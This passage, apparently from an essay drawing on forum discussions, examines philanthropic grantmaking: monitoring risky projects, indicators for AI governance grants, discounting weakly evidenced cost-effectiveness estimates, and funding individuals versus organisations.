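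If nobody can tell success from failure, the project gets the full 11 either way. It produces 8.8 on average, but the same money would have produced 11 elsewhere. The project is worth starting if its chance of success is above about 8% when funders can stop a failing project, or above 50% when they can't.

One commenter agreed with the principle but said founders could model all of it explicitly, including the donations they would divert from other charities. The commenter recalled that Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found charities, had done this, and that failing charities had closed in their first year or two. Another commenter thought such models could easily go wrong, because a founder has so many effects to consider that they could miss one that changes the answer. This commenter thought funders should work out the best use of their own money, and charities should give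 them the information they need.

AGB has been happy to give "risky" money to founders they trust to monitor the work and to stop or switch, and has usually given nothing to founders they don't. This approach relies heavily on the founders' honesty, since someone who admits that a project has failed may lose their salary. AGB also accepted that the case for not starting a project is clearer when monitoring is "basically impossible" and the estimate will never get more precise, but thought this was "actually pretty rare".

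### What there is to monitor in AI safety

AI safety might be one of the rare cases where results are hard to judge. An AI policy advocate on the forum compared it with malaria. People who run a malaria programme broadly agree on what to measure, and if the nets are working well, the staff handing them out will probably notice. If a grant slightly lowers the odds of an AI catastrophe, there is no agreed sign of it, and a funder is unlikely to notice any sign without deliberately looking. The advocate added that such grants are harder to judge but can be judged, and suggested counting meetings with politicians, positive press mentions, endorsements in congressional press releases, and edits to bills.

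*AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, a forum post by someone who advises donors, argues that monitoring a grant's progress is simple, even though evaluating its impact is hard. The funder and grantee agree on indicators in writing before the grant is paid, the grantee estimates the probability of meeting each one, and they score the results once a year. If a group gives each of ten indicators an 80% chance and meets only three, both the group and its funder learn something about the group's judgement. The author thinks most donors in effective altruism never find out whether their grants worked, and that the problem is worst in AI governance (the policies and institutions that control AI).

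In the comments on *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, the author estimated that reporting takes under half a day if the indicators need no specially collected data, though a common excuse is that it takes too long. Reporting on the post's sample plan, which has three pass-or-fail indicators, would take less than ten minutes.

Choosing the indicators is harder. One grant report called a project a success because it had made 20 policy recommendations. A group can make 20 recommendations whether or not any official reads them, so the number would be the same in AGB's 40% case and in the 60% case. The author also recalled an organisation that was proud of having placed someone in government who wrote the memo on an AI safety decision for the US National Security Council. About a week before the organisation reported this, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.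 The memo was evidence that this person had access rather than influence, though they might still win the next argument.

Edits to bills are a better sign than meetings or memos, because they show that a politician acted on the advice. Even then, the law might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Monitoring can therefore expose a project that nobody listens to, but it will often miss an influential one that has the wrong idea.

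It doesn't have to catch every failure, however. The table uses the same invented figures as before and assumes that real successes always continue.

| Share of failures stopped after the trial | Expected spending | Good done | Good per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 8.8 | 1.76 |
| Half | 8 | 8.8 | 1.10 |
| A third | 9 | 8.8 | 0.98 |
| None | 11 | 8.8 | 0.80 |

The project is worth starting if monitoring catches more than about 37% of failures. That seems achievable in AI safety, where many projects presumably fail in ordinary ways, such as not finishing the research or not finding anyone to use it.

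The assumption about successes is more doubtful. A policy proposal might sit unused for years until an accident makes politicians want it, and a strict funder would have stopped paying long before. If a funder using the indicators stops half the projects that would have succeeded as well as half of those that would have failed, the indicators are no better than a coin toss, and the project is back to 0.8.

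AGB's example also assumes that a failed project has no effect. A failed safety project might help companies build dangerous AI sooner. Stopping the project prevents further harm of this kind, but the researchers can't take back results they have already published.

### Comparing weak evidence with weak evidence

Donors often have to decide on a grant before there are any results, so they must rely on an estimate of how much good it will do. In the comments under their post on multiplier arguments, AGB explained that they mark down estimates that rest on weak evidence because, in their experience, interventions overwhelmingly look worse the more closely people examine them. Choosing the projects with the highest estimates would produce this pattern even if everyone were honest. If ten projects are equally good but each estimate could be several times too high or too low, the highest estimate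 is probably too high.

In comparing animal welfare with global health, AGB said that most animal welfare interventions are basically advocacy, which they think advocates tend to overrate, while GiveWell's top charities rest on much stronger evidence. AGB tries to compare options whose estimates would hold up about equally well under scrutiny. A donor who accepts weak evidence for helping animals should also accept it for helping people, and then look for the best global health option by that standard.

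AGB's example was Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and which AGB supports. After looking into its finances, AGB estimated that an extra dollar given to it had about ten times the effect of a dollar given directly to a top charity. Another forum member, Joel Tan, estimated 13 times. AGB had also seen claims of 5 to 20 times for campaigns to eliminate lead poisoning, but had not checked those as carefully. By AGB's tenfold estimate, an animal charity that looks 30 times as good as bed nets is only three times as good as Giving What We Can, the option it should be competing with.

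After this correction and one other, AGB put animal welfare's advantage at around 3.3 times, still assuming that only pleasure and suffering matter. They were less sure than usual that closer scrutiny would lower the figure further, because the researchers behind it seemed to have made some cautious assumptions.

A donor can use the same method for AI grants, although AGB wrote none of this about AI. Suppose someone estimates that, per dollar, an AI policy group does 50 times as much good as bed nets and global health advocacy does 10 times as much. The AI group then looks 5 times as good as the advocacy. But if closer scrutiny would halve the estimate for advocacy and cut the one for AI to a tenth, both would come out at 5 times as good as bed nets, and the AI group would have no advantage.

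The AI estimate may shrink more. AGB thought animal welfare was even less robust than global health advocacy, partly because nobody can ask the animals how they feel, which makes it easier to do harm without noticing. They did not know how to put a number on this. If no AI catastrophe happens, nobody can tell whether a particular grant helped prevent one. Technical researchers are better placed than policy groups because they can test a safety method on existing models, although a method that works on those may fail on more capable ones.

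A longtermist can reply that a factor of ten hardly matters because AI work is thousands of times better than bed nets. But estimates that large come from multiplying the size of the future by a guess about how much a grant improves the odds. The guess could be too high by far more than a factor of ten, and the grant could even make the odds worse.

In practice, there may be no numerical estimate to discount. A former grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team wrote in 2026 that grantmaking in global health and animal welfare relied more on quantitative models, while staff working on catastrophic risks only sometimes made rough calculations. Without an estimate, a donor can't easily compare an AI grant with the best global health option.

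### One-off grants and institutions

In December 2024, a forum reader asked AGB why they gave mostly to established organisations. AGB replied that the common practice of giving promising individuals one-off grants was "pretty dysfunctional". AGB said these grants take funders a lot of time to evaluate and cause applicants "a lot of pain and heartache". AGB added that most people would rather be employees than contractors, and that even contractors usually have far better job security than people who live from grant to grant.

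AGB also doubted that the results were good enough to make up for this. As they understood it, large private-sector organisations are generally more productive than small ones, up to sizes well beyond anything in effective altruism, because they spread their fixed costs and let employees specialise. AGB said none of this was "a hard no". They have made such grants themselves, sometimes because they knew an opportunity much better than other funders did.

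The process sounds less like a one-off in the former grantmaker's account. The grantmaker reads an applicant's proposal, investigates, and writes a recommendation for senior staff if it seems worth funding. They can suggest a different budget, push the applicant to be more ambitious, or make the second half of the money conditional on milestones. Grantmakers also think up new organisations and look for people to found them. The former grantmaker guessed that a third of their own time went on other work, such as advising grantees and introducing people to each other.

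Their best public example is MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety. It received its first $250,000 from the funder in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. AGB hopes for this pattern, in which a cheap trial succeeds and then absorbs much more money. The MATS case also resembles AGB's own early gifts to 80,000 Hours and Charity Science.

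But the funder itself chose MATS as an example of success, so it is weak evidence about the average grant. Counting jobs also doesn't show how much the people in them reduce the risk. The former grantmaker admitted that many of the most impressive cases were too sensitive to describe, so readers had to take them on trust ("trust me bro").

The former grantmaker's account supports AGB on how much work evaluation takes. The former grantmaker estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work full-time, and says that proposals that may well have deserved funding were rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. The shortage could get worse. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), lukeprog wrote that dozens of philanthropists were hoping to spend tens of billions.

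One commenter calculated that each grantmaker was responsible for about $10 million a year. A grantmaker could spend that on ten grants of $1 million to organisations or 200 grants of $50,000 to individuals. Making 200 grants would leave little more than one working day for each, and reviewing rejected applications would take up some of that time. A funder with few staff and a lot of money therefore has a practical reason to prefer organisations, even if some individuals would do more with each dollar.

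Institutions may also find it easier to act on bad results. An AI safety group can move a researcher from a failing project to a better one, whereas an individual who reports failure may lose their only income. The group still has an incentive to keep its funders happy, so it may describe a failing project as promising for as long as it can. Conditional funding helps if the grantmaker can name milestones that a failing project would miss.
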